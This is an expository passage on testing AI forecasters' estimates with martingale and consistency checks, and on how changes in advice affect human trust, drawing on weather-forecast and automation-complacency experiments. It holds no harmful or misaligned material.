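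The designer can also check whether anything else known at the time predicts the revisions. Mankiw and Shapiro tested whether Treasury bill rates, stock market returns and the season of the year predicted revisions to the official estimates of American output. They found that none did, but warned that their sample was small. They did find that one small revision, between the estimates published 45 and 75 days after the quarter, was predictable and upward on average, but they suspected a statistical accident. For the supplier adviser, the checks could include the day of the week and the number of articles the search returned. If the estimate tends to rise on Mondays and fall on Tuesdays, the cause is probably the news sites' publishing schedule rather than the supplier.

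A correlation near zero does not prove that the adviser is sound, because the effects of noise and slow adjustment can cancel out. If an adviser moves halfway to the right figure each day, and news changes that figure by about 10 points a day, random noise with a standard deviation of about 4 points would bring the correlation between successive revisions to zero. The designer should also check the correlation between revisions two days apart, which would still be positive because slow adjustment continues for days, while independent noise affects only the correlation between neighbouring revisions.

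### Movement should match the uncertainty it removes

Augenblick and Rabin use the martingale property to derive a different test, which compares how much an estimate moves with how much its uncertainty falls. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in the estimate, and uncertainty at any moment as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current estimate. Uncertainty peaks at 0.25 when the estimate is 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%. If a forecaster updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

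To prove this, let today's estimate be *p* and tomorrow's be *p*′, which equals *p* on average. The expected squared change is the average of *p*′² minus *p*². The expected fall in uncertainty is *p* − *p*² minus the average of *p*′ − *p*′², which simplifies to the same quantity.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with two coin tosses and the probability that both will land heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is heads and the second is tails, the probability goes from 25% to 50% and then to 0%. The movement is 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16, which is more than the initial uncertainty. Two heads also give 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and stays there, so the movement is only 1/16. The four outcomes are equally likely, and their average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

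Every forecaster in this example updates perfectly, yet none of the individual paths has the expected movement, so one path proves very little. The supplier adviser's estimates of 30, 45, 35, 60 and 75% have a movement of 0.12 before the delivery date. The final step brings the total to 0.18 if the supplier misses the delivery and the estimate rises to 100%, or to 0.68 if the delivery arrives and the estimate falls to 0%. The starting uncertainty was 0.21, so the same five estimates would look slightly too steady after a missed delivery and far too volatile after a successful one.

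A single path is evidence of excessive movement only when the movement is enormous. Augenblick and Rabin show that a correct forecaster who starts at 50% will exceed a movement of 2.69 at most 5% of the time, however the news arrives. Reaching that total would take about 30 swings of 30 points each. They believe the true limit is nearer 1.31, based on numerical work, and put it at about 0.65 for one common pattern of news. But a manager will rarely know which pattern applies.

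A single steady series of estimates cannot show that the estimates moved too little or that the designer smoothed them. Suppose a delivery will be late only if a machine breaks down. The breakdown could happen on any of 100 days, and the total risk is 50%. On each day without a breakdown, the correct estimate of the risk falls by less than one percentage point. If the machine never fails, the estimate slides to zero with a total movement (the sum of the squared daily changes) of about 0.003, even though the expected movement at the start was 0.25.

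The test becomes useful over many deliveries. For 200 series that all start at 50%, the total movement should average 50, and it will lie between about 15 and 85 at least 95% of the time, however the news arrives. A more sensitive version, which assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, needs a total movement of at least 3 across all the series. If the adviser typically starts at 30%, each delivery contributes about 0.21, so the manager would need records of about 15 deliveries to use it.

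Random noise adds twice its variance to the expected excess movement at each step, while underreaction reduces movement, so the two can cancel here too. Over ten days, noise with a standard deviation of 5 points adds 0.05 to the total. If underreaction removes 0.05, the total will look perfect even though the adviser is too jumpy on quiet days and too slow on important ones. Faults at different times can also cancel. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's datasets, movement and uncertainty reduction almost balanced over whole series, but forecasts overreacted early on and underreacted later. A designer should therefore apply the test separately to quiet days and days with major news, and to early and late estimates.

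Augenblick and Rabin also applied their test to real forecasts. More than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 moved their estimates 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The people who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. An algorithm that estimated the chance of winning during baseball games moved its estimates slightly too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by close to the justified amount after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

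Smoothing might well have improved the geopolitical forecasts, because those forecasters revised too quickly. It would have made the forecasts of Nordhaus's professional forecasters worse, because they already revised too slowly.

### Tests for a full range of outcomes

The manager may also want to know how late the parts will be, so an adviser might give a probability for each possible number of days. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) provides a test for a series of such forecasts about one event. The test requires each forecast to match how often the outcomes occur given all the forecasts issued so far, which is the stricter kind of calibration that the forgetful adviser lacked.

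The test compares each forecast with the next. The tester draws one possible delay at random from tomorrow's forecast, then finds its percentile in today's forecast. For the last forecast in the series, the tester uses the actual delay instead of a random draw. If the adviser revises its forecasts correctly, the percentiles will be spread evenly between 0 and 100 and independent of one another. If they bunch together, or if earlier forecasts predict them, the revisions are flawed.

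Wilkinson and Ferro's first example is a forecaster who knows the best estimate but is reluctant to change too much, so moves only halfway to it from the previous forecast. If a storm adds four days to the expected delay, this forecaster adds two days at first, one more the next day and half a day after that. Anyone who saw the first revision could predict the others. After bad news, delays drawn from tomorrow's forecast will therefore tend to fall in the upper half of today's forecast, which the test can detect.

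The smoothed supplier display used the same halfway rule. A manager who knew the rule could reverse it by doubling today's displayed figure and subtracting yesterday's. On day 4, doubling 48.1% and subtracting 36.3% gives 59.9%, which matches the hidden estimate of 60% apart from rounding. This smoothing therefore hides the current estimate only from users who don't know the rule or don't do the calculation.

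Their second example is an error that Nordhaus's test would miss. The forecaster gets the centre of each forecast right but believes that daily shocks are twice as large as they really are. The revisions to the expected delay are uncorrelated, as they should be, but every forecast covers too wide a range. With four days of shocks to come, the true chance of finishing more than four days later than expected might be 2%, but the forecaster would say 16%. A manager who orders a backup to guard against long delays would order one far too often. The percentiles in Wilkinson and Ferro's test would bunch around the middle, because the forecasts change less than their stated uncertainty implies. This error can't arise with a yes-or-no question, because the probability is the entire forecast.

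The test can also miss faults. Wilkinson and Ferro construct a series of three forecasts in which each neighbouring pair passes the test but the first and third do not match. Testing every second forecast can reveal such a fault, much as checking revisions two days apart can reveal slow adjustment hidden by noise.

More seriously, the test mainly checks whether the forecasts are consistent with each other, and only the last comparison involves what happened. An adviser that confused two suppliers and made excellent forecasts about the wrong one would probably pass. So would an adviser that reported the same long-run range of delays every day. Augenblick and Rabin's test has a similar limit, since a forecaster who misses some of the news but handles the rest correctly will pass it. Designers therefore also need Brier scores to check that the estimates are correct and informative.

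### Checking related forecasts against each other

All these tests require a record of past forecasts, which a new adviser doesn't have. The designer can instead ask the adviser several related questions at once and check whether the answers are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) assembles ten such checks. One applies the martingale property before any news arrives. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a port strike at 20%, and the chance of a missed delivery at 80% with a strike and 30% without one. Its overall estimate for a missed delivery should be 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%, or 40%. If it reports 30% instead, the designer knows immediately that at least one of the four answers is wrong.

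Paleka and colleagues ran the checks on models of that time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, and for some of the checks the correlation was above 0.9. But when the researchers built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove inconsistencies, it became more consistent only on the checks it had been adjusted for, and its accuracy did not improve.

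Yuan and colleagues later improved accuracy and consistency together. For each question, they generated related ones, such as the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and stricter or looser versions of the same event. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately. The researchers then gave the answers and the reasoning behind them to a smaller model they had trained on past questions, which produced revised forecasts. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82–90%.

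They compared this with simpler methods:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency between stricter and looser versions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest adjustment that makes the answers consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the answers | +4.0% | −100% |

Averaging ten runs made the forecasts more consistent, even though nobody had asked for consistency, because noise had caused some of the contradictions. The averaged forecasts were also not significantly different in accuracy from the trained model's. A developer without training data could therefore get much of the benefit by asking each question several times and averaging the answers.

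The smallest possible adjustment works less well because it ignores which answer is better supported. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, so the smallest adjustment sets both forecasts to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the adjustment makes it worse. Even then, the total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025, because the second forecast improves by more than the first worsens. The total error always falls when the consistency rules are correct, because the smallest adjustment brings the forecasts as a set closer to the true probabilities. But the manager may care about only one of the questions, and the forecast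 for that one can get worse.

The trained model's gain in accuracy does not seem to come from consistency either. When Yuan and colleagues removed the consistency reward from its training, the model was just as accurate, with its Brier score improving by 9.7%, but contradictions between stricter and looser versions fell by only 37%. When they kept the reward but hid the reasoning from the model, its forecasts were still mostly consistent, but its Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The model became more accurate mainly by weighing the evidence behind each answer, which neither averaging across days nor adjusting the numbers can do.

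## How people react when advice changes

Smoothing that does more than remove noise makes advice less accurate, so the argument for it depends on whether people lose trust in good advice when it changes. The closest tests come from weather forecasting, where forecasters sometimes hold back a revision because they fear losing the public's trust.

### Three experiments with snow forecasts

In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) asked psychology students at the University of Washington to advise schools on whether to close for snow. The students saw a Monday forecast and a Tuesday forecast of Wednesday's snowfall, then decided. They lost 2 points for closing a school. If they left it open, they lost 6 points if at least six inches fell and none otherwise. Students who kept enough points earned cash. They rated their trust in the forecasts on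 a six-point scale before and after they learned how much snow had fallen.

The researchers varied consistency and accuracy separately. Tuesday's forecast either repeated Monday's or changed it, and either matched the snowfall exactly or missed it by two inches and fell on the wrong side of the six-inch line. Among the 363 students analysed in the first experiment, the average trust rating after the outcome was 3.21 for unchanged forecasts and 3.07 for changed ones. Accuracy mattered more, with averages of 3.35 for right forecasts and 2.93 for wrong ones.

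| Tuesday's forecast | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, unchanged | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Right, changed | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Wrong, unchanged | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Wrong, changed | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

In the first two experiments, students trusted a changed forecast that proved right more than an unchanged one that proved wrong. In the third, the difference was only 0.10 and could easily be due to chance.

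No single experiment made the comparison completely fair. In the first, the changes were two inches when Tuesday's forecast was right but one inch when it was wrong. Every error crossed the six-inch line, but only half of the changes did, so changes may have seemed less important because fewer affected the decision. In the second, with 162 students, every change was two inches, but half still didn't cross the line.

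The third experiment, with 158 students, made every change cross it. This required including some odd cases in which a correct forecast became wrong, such as a forecast that went from four inches to six before four inches fell. Students may have given the forecaster some credit for Monday's correct figure, which would make errors look less damaging than they are.

Changes in advice lowered trust more in the experiments that compared them more fairly with errors. They lowered it by 0.14 points in the first experiment, 0.20 in the second and about 0.35 in the third, while errors lowered it by between 0.39 and 0.45 in all three. In the third experiment, which was the best controlled, a change lowered trust by more than three-quarters as much as an error of the same size.

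Some of that loss may be a penalty for Monday's error. If the forecast changed and Tuesday's figure was right, Monday's must have been wrong, and the final question was about "this week's forecasts" as a whole. Smoothing can't prevent that part of the loss, because Monday's figure would have been wrong whatever the forecaster did on Tuesday.

### Trading accuracy for trust

Burgeno and Joslyn advise forecasters not to sacrifice accuracy for consistency. However, they mainly compare a changed forecast that is right with an unchanged one that is wrong. A designer who smooths an adviser's estimates usually gives up much less accuracy than that.

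The averages in the table allow a rough estimate for smaller sacrifices in accuracy. Suppose a forecaster changes every forecast and gets 80% of the final ones right. With the ratings from the first experiment, average trust would be 0.8 × 3.25 + 0.2 × 2.90 = 3.18. A forecaster who never changed a forecast would get the same average by being right only 45% of the time. That figure is 28% with the ratings from the second experiment and 6% with those from the third.

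These numbers are probably too low. Forecasters in the main trials were right half the time, and if students had seen a forecaster miss far more often, they would probably have rated all its forecasts lower. Even so, the ratings suggest that a steady forecaster could lose a fair amount of accuracy before losing its advantage in trust.

That isn't a good reason to prefer the steady forecaster. Someone who trusts an adviser that is right 45% of the time as much as one that is right 80% of the time is relying too much on the less accurate one. Steadiness would help if changes made people ignore good advice, but the students rated changed forecasts as slightly less trustworthy and still used the newest figure. When the forecast changed, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own snowfall estimate by 0.79 to 0.85 inches, compared with 0.04 to 0.13 inches for an extra inch in Monday's.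 However, they had no other source of information, whereas a purchasing manager who loses faith in an adviser can call the supplier.

### What people infer from a change

The students also took a change as a sign of uncertainty. After each forecast, they gave the smallest and largest snowfalls that wouldn't surprise them. In the first experiment, the gap between the two averaged 3.35 inches when the forecast stayed the same and 3.53 inches when it changed.

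Changes in the forecast also affected decisions. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, students closed 9% of schools if the forecast hadn't changed and 23% if it had. When Tuesday's forecast was seven inches, they closed nearly all the schools either way (95% and 91%). Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that a change makes people more cautious. Another possible cause is that students remembered Monday's forecast. In half the cases where the forecast changed to four inches, it had been six, which was enough to close a school.

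Within the experiment, the students were mistaken to see a change as a sign of uncertainty, because changed and unchanged forecasts were wrong equally often. Their extra caution still helped, because six inches fell in half of the main trials even after a four-inch forecast. Students therefore lost 3 points on average by leaving a school open and 2 by closing it. With real forecasts, frequent large changes often do mean that the outcome is hard to predict.

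### When changes raised trust

*The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) reports a later experiment that found the opposite effect on trust. It replaced the small, tidy changes with more realistic ones of up to eight inches. Burgeno and Joslyn took forecasts for many places in a storm that crossed the eastern United States in February 2017, and adjusted some to get a better mix of rises, falls and unchanged forecasts. The analysis covered 398 students, who made 130 decisions each.

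Larger changes in the snowfall forecast went with higher trust. Each extra inch of change reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 7%, while each extra inch of error raised them by 15%. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that people take a change as a sign that the forecast is uncertain, so a miss seems less wrong. Consistent with this, the range of snowfall that students considered possible widened by 0.62 inches for every inch of change.

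If this explanation is right, changes should help most when the forecast is wrong. An exploratory model in the paper's appendix fits that prediction. When Tuesday's forecast was exactly right, each inch of change raised the odds of a lower rating by about 6%. When the forecast was one inch off, a change made almost no difference, and when it was three inches off, each inch of change lowered the odds by about 12%. Only a fifth of the forecasts were exactly right, so the overall result mostly reflects the wrong ones. In the 2020 experiments, changes also reduced trust most when the forecast was right, but they never increased it.

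The explanation doesn't easily account for the ratings that students gave before they knew the outcome. Students had no miss to forgive yet, but each inch of change was still associated with higher trust, reducing the odds of a lower rating by about 5%.

Burgeno and Joslyn mention other possible causes, including the storm itself. Of the forecasts that changed, 61% rose, and in 72% of those cases even more snow fell than the higher forecast predicted. Students who expected the trend to continue would have seen it confirmed. A trial's outcome can't explain ratings that students gave before seeing it, but over 130 trials they may have learned that a rising forecast usually meant heavy snow. Another possible cause is that only 31% of the changes crossed the six-inch line, compared with at least half in the earlier experiments.

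A simpler possibility is that big changes came with easy decisions. The size of the change correlated at 0.67 with the chance of at least six inches of snow, and when a forecast jumps to twelve inches, closing the school is an easy choice. Students were asked how far they trusted the forecast "to help you make your decision", so the ease of the decision may have affected their answers.

The students' decisions suggest the same thing. Overall, the odds of closing rose by 44% with each inch of change. If caution explained this, change should also have led to more closures on days when it was better to stay open. But another model in the appendix shows that the odds of closing fell by 9% with each inch of change on those days, and rose by about 53% on days when it was better to close. The amount of snow in the forecast could produce this pattern even if the change itself had no effect. So the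 2023 experiment shows that frequent changes need not damage trust, but it doesn't establish that they increase it.

Half of the students also saw a calibrated probability of at least six inches of snow. This reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 20%. It also led them to close more schools when the chance was above one in three, the break-even point given the costs, and fewer when it was below. Adding a probability had made no significant difference in the first of the 2020 experiments, but those probabilities were uninformative because six inches fell half the time whatever the stated figure. A calibrated probability therefore seems a better way to communicate uncertainty than leaving people to guess it from changes in the forecast.

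### Steadiness as a sign of skill

Other research supports the forecasters' worry about changes. In an experiment by Losee and Joslyn (2018), which Burgeno and Joslyn describe, people trusted thunderstorm and snow forecasts more when successive forecasts agreed. Some changes were expressed in words, such as from a "dusting of snow" to "several inches", so the effect isn't limited to small numerical revisions.

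Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, proposed that people like to be consistent because it signals personal and intellectual strength. In *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), they ran a principal–agent experiment, in which one person acts on behalf of another. Consistency was associated with skill and other people valued it, which led participants to act more consistently.

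Judging advisers this way makes some sense. Suppose the purchasing manager asks two AI advisers the same question twice. One adviser's answers have random errors of about 3 percentage points, and the other's about 10. The first adviser's two answers will typically differ by about 4 points and the second's by about 14, so the manager can tell which adviser is noisier without waiting for the delivery.

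The inference fails if news arrives between the two answers. A good adviser should then change its estimate, and one that ignored the news would look steadier. It also fails if the designer has smoothed the display, because the steadiness then reflects the designer's settings rather than the adviser's skill. If people reward consistency, human advisers also have a reason to repeat an answer they no longer believe.

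In Burgeno and Joslyn's 2020 experiments, changes to a forecast lowered trust by nearly the same amount before people knew the outcome (0.14, 0.19 and 0.32 points on the rating scale) as afterwards (0.14, 0.20 and about 0.35). If people treat steadiness as a sign of skill, the loss should be larger before the outcome. Burgeno and Joslyn report that it was larger afterwards, but they base this on standardised effect sizes. The losses in rating points give little support to either view.

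The loss of trust didn't build up either. Each fictional forecasting company issued six forecasts, and either all of them changed or none did. Trust rose or fell significantly over the six forecasts in only one of 24 cases. Burgeno and Joslyn think students may have judged each forecast separately instead of forming an opinion of the company. But six forecasts in one sitting may be too few to form such an opinion, and a manager who consults an adviser every morning for months has much more to go on.

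### Expecting a revision to continue

People may also infer a trend from a revision. Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, told 243 Americans about two successive forecasts of the chance that the world would warm by about 3°C by 2100. The first was either 60% or 80%, and the second was always 70%. Participants then guessed the next forecast, which would be made ten years later. If the forecaster uses all the available information, the martingale property implies that the best guess is 70% in both cases.

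Most people expected the trend to continue. When a climate scientist had made the forecasts, the average guess was 76.7% after a rise and 63.8% after a fall. These guesses would be sensible if the scientist revised too slowly, as human experts often do, so the researchers told other participants that the forecasts came from a computer model. Most still expected the trend to continue (63% of them after a rise and 74% after a fall), and the average guesses were 69.2% and 59.5%. The average after a rise was slightly below 70% because some participants gave very low figures.

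Hohle and Teigen (2019), in *When probabilities change*, found that the effect persisted when people thought about the reasons for the revision, and even when two different experts had made the two forecasts. It disappeared when people saw an earlier forecast that broke the trend, as in the sequence 70%, 60%, 70%. A manager who can see two weeks of an adviser's estimates may therefore be less likely to imagine a trend than one who sees only today's and yesterday's.

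The direction of a revision can also change how likely the event feels. University of Toronto's *What's the likelihood of THAT happening?* describes research by Sam Maglio and Evan Polman in which a 30% chance felt larger after an upward revision than after a downward one. Pacific Standard's *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making* reports that the result held for topics as different as climate change and alien life. In a field experiment at a farmers' market, a small upward revision to the chance that an expensive wine was defective led people to choose a much cheaper, lower-quality one.

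In the snow experiments, far fewer estimates continued the trend. In the first of the 2020 experiments, 10% of the students' estimates after a rising forecast were higher than Tuesday's figure, and 12% after a falling forecast were lower. In the third, the shares were 4% and 8%. The difference may come from the questions. Burgeno and Joslyn asked how much snow would fall the next day, while Hohle and Teigen asked for a new forecast ten years later and told participants that forecasts may change over time, which encourages people to name a different number.

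When the supplier adviser's estimate moves because of noise, it is a mistake to expect it to keep moving in the same direction, because noise tends to reverse. That expectation is reasonable if the designer displays only half of each change, since the rest will appear later. Removing noise therefore protects people who see trends in random changes, but heavy smoothing creates real trends.

A revision in the wrong direction can also hurt an adviser's reputation. In Hohle and Teigen's later experiments, when the event occurred, people judged a forecast that had dropped from 50% to 40% as less accurate than a single forecast of 40%. The two final forecasts have the same Brier score. The drop moved the estimate away from what happened, but it may still have been the right response to the evidence at the time.

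### Two sources that disagree

A manager might also get different answers from two advisers on the same morning. In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021) gave 349 students two snow forecasts at once, from different companies, and asked them to rate how much they trusted each.

Disagreement between forecasts slightly lowered trust in a forecast before the outcome, from 3.11 to 2.95. It lowered students' confidence in their own decisions by about twice as much, from 3.27 to 2.93. As in the experiments with successive forecasts, students expected a wider range of outcomes when the forecasts differed (3.18 inches compared with 2.71) and closed more schools (63% compared with 57%).

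Once students knew the outcome, accuracy mattered far more than agreement. They gave right forecasts an average trust rating of 3.51 and wrong ones 2.40. They trusted a wrong forecast slightly more if the other company had disagreed with it (2.49) than if it had agreed (2.31). Su and colleagues think the disagreement had prepared students for an error. But in those cases the other company's forecast was right, so students may also have been more forgiving because that forecast had saved them from a bad decision.

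The students combined the two forecasts differently from how they combined successive ones. Their estimates were close to the average of the two, with slightly more weight on the higher figure. Averaging makes sense when neither source is known to be better or more recent.

### When the recommendation itself changes

The snow forecasts gave students a number and left the decision to them. Burgeno and Joslyn warn that people may be less tolerant of changes in advice about what to do. They cite a study of African Americans' decisions not to evacuate New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina, which suggests that conflicting evacuation orders made the danger seem less severe and contributed to people staying. In the snow experiments, changes were associated with more caution. But many other things affected people's choices before the hurricane, so we can't conclude from this difference that changing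 a recommendation is worse than changing a forecast.

Holding a recommendation steady can also backfire. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) gives the example of the World Health Organization, which advised in January 2020 that face masks were of limited use to the general public. It kept to that position in April, partly to save masks for health workers, although new evidence suggested that masks might slow the spread of COVID-19. Burgeno argues that this left the organisation open to later criticism for both inconsistency and inaccuracy. A revision may look worse when it is delayed, although nobody can know how the public would have reacted to an earlier one.

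### From snow forecasts to AI advisers

The results of these experiments apply only partly to AI advisers. The snow experiments all used students from one university, who had years of experience with weather forecasts. They probably knew that forecasts improve as the day approaches, so they had good reason to treat a change as an update. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question twice in a minute has no such reason, and may take a different answer as a sign that the system is guessing.

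The experiments also left out the main practical drawback of changing advice, which is having to undo earlier decisions. Students made only one decision, after the last forecast, whereas the purchasing manager may have to cancel an order. A manager could reasonably be annoyed by changes that caused the students no trouble.

Unlike a snow forecast, a chatbot can explain why it changed its answer, and depending on how good the explanation is, users might find the change acceptable or alarming. A chatbot may also change its answer because the user objected. The user might then trust it more for listening or less for giving in, and we can't tell which from ratings of snow forecasts.

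The students learned the snowfall right after each decision, so they could judge the forecasts by results, whereas users of AI advisers often wait weeks to learn the outcome or never do. The ratings students gave before learning the snowfall are therefore a better guide to how those users would react, and these fell by no more than about a third of a point when the forecast changed. The drop could be larger or smaller with real consequences and months of use.

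People's strong preference for the newest forecast is more likely to carry over, since it appeared with both artificial and realistic forecasts. It could be a problem for AI advice. If the manager asks twice in one morning and gets 44% and then 53%, with no news in between, the best estimate is the average, 48.5%. A manager who treats the second answer as an update will order the backup, when averaging the two would have led her to wait. The students in Su and colleagues' experiment did average when they saw two forecasts side by side, so showing both answers together might help the manager average them too.

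## How steady advice affects people's checking

A manager who gets 44% and then 53% on the same morning may act on the wrong figure, but at least knows that it is uncertain. If the adviser shows 48% every time, the manager can't see that uncertainty. After several months in which the figure rarely changes or causes trouble, the manager may stop checking it and miss the mornings when it is wrong.

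### How checking declines

Checking takes time that the manager could spend on other work. At first the manager might telephone the supplier whenever an estimate looks odd. Most calls confirm the estimate, so the manager makes fewer of them. The manager then finds fewer errors, and the adviser looks better than it is. Suppose the adviser makes a serious error on one morning in 20. A manager who checks every morning will find about ten errors in 200 mornings, while one who checks a random tenth of them will find about one. Unless late deliveries reveal the other errors, the second manager could easily conclude that the adviser is almost always right.

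Some of this decline is sensible, because checking a reliable system as often as an unreliable one wastes time. The decline becomes complacency when people check less than the system's error rate justifies. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attention plays a central role in both complacency and automation bias, and simple practice does not overcome complacency. The review reports that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person does not guarantee that someone will notice an error.

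### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem that the system didn't flag. For example, the adviser reports 20% after a fire at the supplier's plant, and the manager overlooks the fire in the morning's news. A commission error is following wrong advice. For example, the adviser reports 70%, and the manager orders a backup although the supplier has just confirmed that the parts are on the truck.

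A smoothed display that rises too slowly after a strike begins can lead to an omission error, and one that falls too slowly after it ends can lead to a commission error. Omission errors are harder to catch, because nothing on the screen prompts the manager to look elsewhere.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) measured how omissions in AI advice affect people's plans. The researchers asked 300 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party, and showed about half of them, chosen at random, suggestions from ChatGPT for two of the events. They had secretly removed three important steps from each set of suggestions. People who saw the suggestions included 17.9% of the missing steps in their plans, compared with 24.7% for people who planned alone.

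The suggestions still improved the plans overall. Plans written with them covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for plans written without them. The advice helped people with the steps it contained, though it also made them less likely to think of steps it left out.

In an earlier experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, 200 people chose whether to see the suggestions, which lacked one important step. People who asked for help included that step in 15.2% of their plans, while people who declined included it in 30.5%. Some of this larger gap probably comes from differences between the two groups, since the people who declined were more confident in their own planning.

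Everyone in these experiments saw one fixed set of suggestions for each event. Someone who asked a chatbot twice and got two different lists might notice a step on the second that was missing from the first. The experiments didn't test whether people catch omissions this way.

### Constant and variable reliability

The best-known evidence that unchanging automation reduces checking comes from a flight simulation. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults keep a target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel in two tanks and watch four gauges for malfunctions, all at the same time. Software detected and fixed most malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the rest within ten seconds. They knew the software was not completely reliable.

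Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. In the constant condition, the software detected 14 in every block for half of the participants and 9 in every block for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Average reliability was therefore the same in both conditions.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, people with variable automation caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the software missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. In the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the software detected no malfunctions. People who had used constant automation then improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than those who had used variable automation.

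The constant group checked less but did no measurably better on the joystick or fuel tasks. The number of failures doesn't explain the result. People whose software always missed seven malfunctions per block had plenty of evidence that it was unreliable, yet they did about as badly as those whose software always missed two. However, each subgroup was very small, so a difference between them could easily have gone undetected.

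Parasuraman and colleagues explain the result with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and they hold that view more firmly each time the device behaves the same way. Variable automation may have kept people from settling on such a view.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported that when reliability was constant, people became substantially worse at detecting failures after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very well whether or not reliability varied. Complacency is therefore a greater risk for a purchasing manager who glances at the adviser between meetings than for someone whose whole job is to monitor it.

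Later work suggests that an explanation can help without making the automation erratic. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, told people how the automation's reliability depended on the context. In situations known to produce poor detection, they detected significantly more failures than participants in previous experiments, though other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

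### Variable reliability is not variable confidence

The gauge software in the flight simulation varied in how often it failed, but it never stated its confidence. An adviser's stated confidence can vary while its overall reliability stays constant, as when it reports 90% for easy cases and 55% for hard ones, with the same mix of cases every month. Reliability can also change while stated confidence hardly does, as when a smoothed adviser becomes less reliable for a few days after a flood.

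So the simulation doesn't show that volatile estimates keep people alert. Adding random changes to the adviser's estimate would make it less accurate without showing the manager when to check. The manager might also start ignoring changes, including those caused by news.

The closest test of letting stated confidence change is McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Fifteen knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other fifteen saw its confidence update continually.

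Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy better. A changing display can help people correct a mistake in time, at least when the changes are informative.

An overall reliability figure is the same on every flight, so it is like an extremely smoothed display. The experiment is good evidence against smoothing that heavily. It doesn't show whether averaging over a few readings would have hurt the pilots, and such averaging might have helped if some of the changes were noise. Pilots also feel within minutes how the aircraft responds, whereas a purchasing manager may wait two weeks to find out whether a decision was right.

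### Trust without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that people who never learn the right answers can trust a bad adviser as much as a good one, which is why slow feedback matters. Participants answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often language models changed participants' minds in that conversation.

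| Experiment | Told the right answers? | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 people) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (140 people) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The rates are lower in the third experiment because the last question was the one participants had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. In the first two experiments, it was the question they felt least sure about, and about 40% would have switched by chance. Without feedback, nearly half of the participants in the third experiment still gave up a correct answer on the advice of an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. More switched with the always-wrong assistant than with the always-right one (48%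 against 38%), but the difference could be due to chance.

Feedback helped people distrust bad assistants, but people also trusted assistants with a good record even when they were wrong. In the first experiment, assistants that had been right four times were assigned a false answer in 24 of the last conversations, and they convinced people in 96% of them. A manager who has seen the adviser succeed for months may be just as easy to mislead when it fails.

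Some people noticed that something was wrong but followed the advice anyway. In the second experiment, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how often the assistant had been incorrect. The always-wrong assistant scored 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0, yet both were about equally persuasive. A general suspicion that an adviser makes mistakes may not help people much in deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

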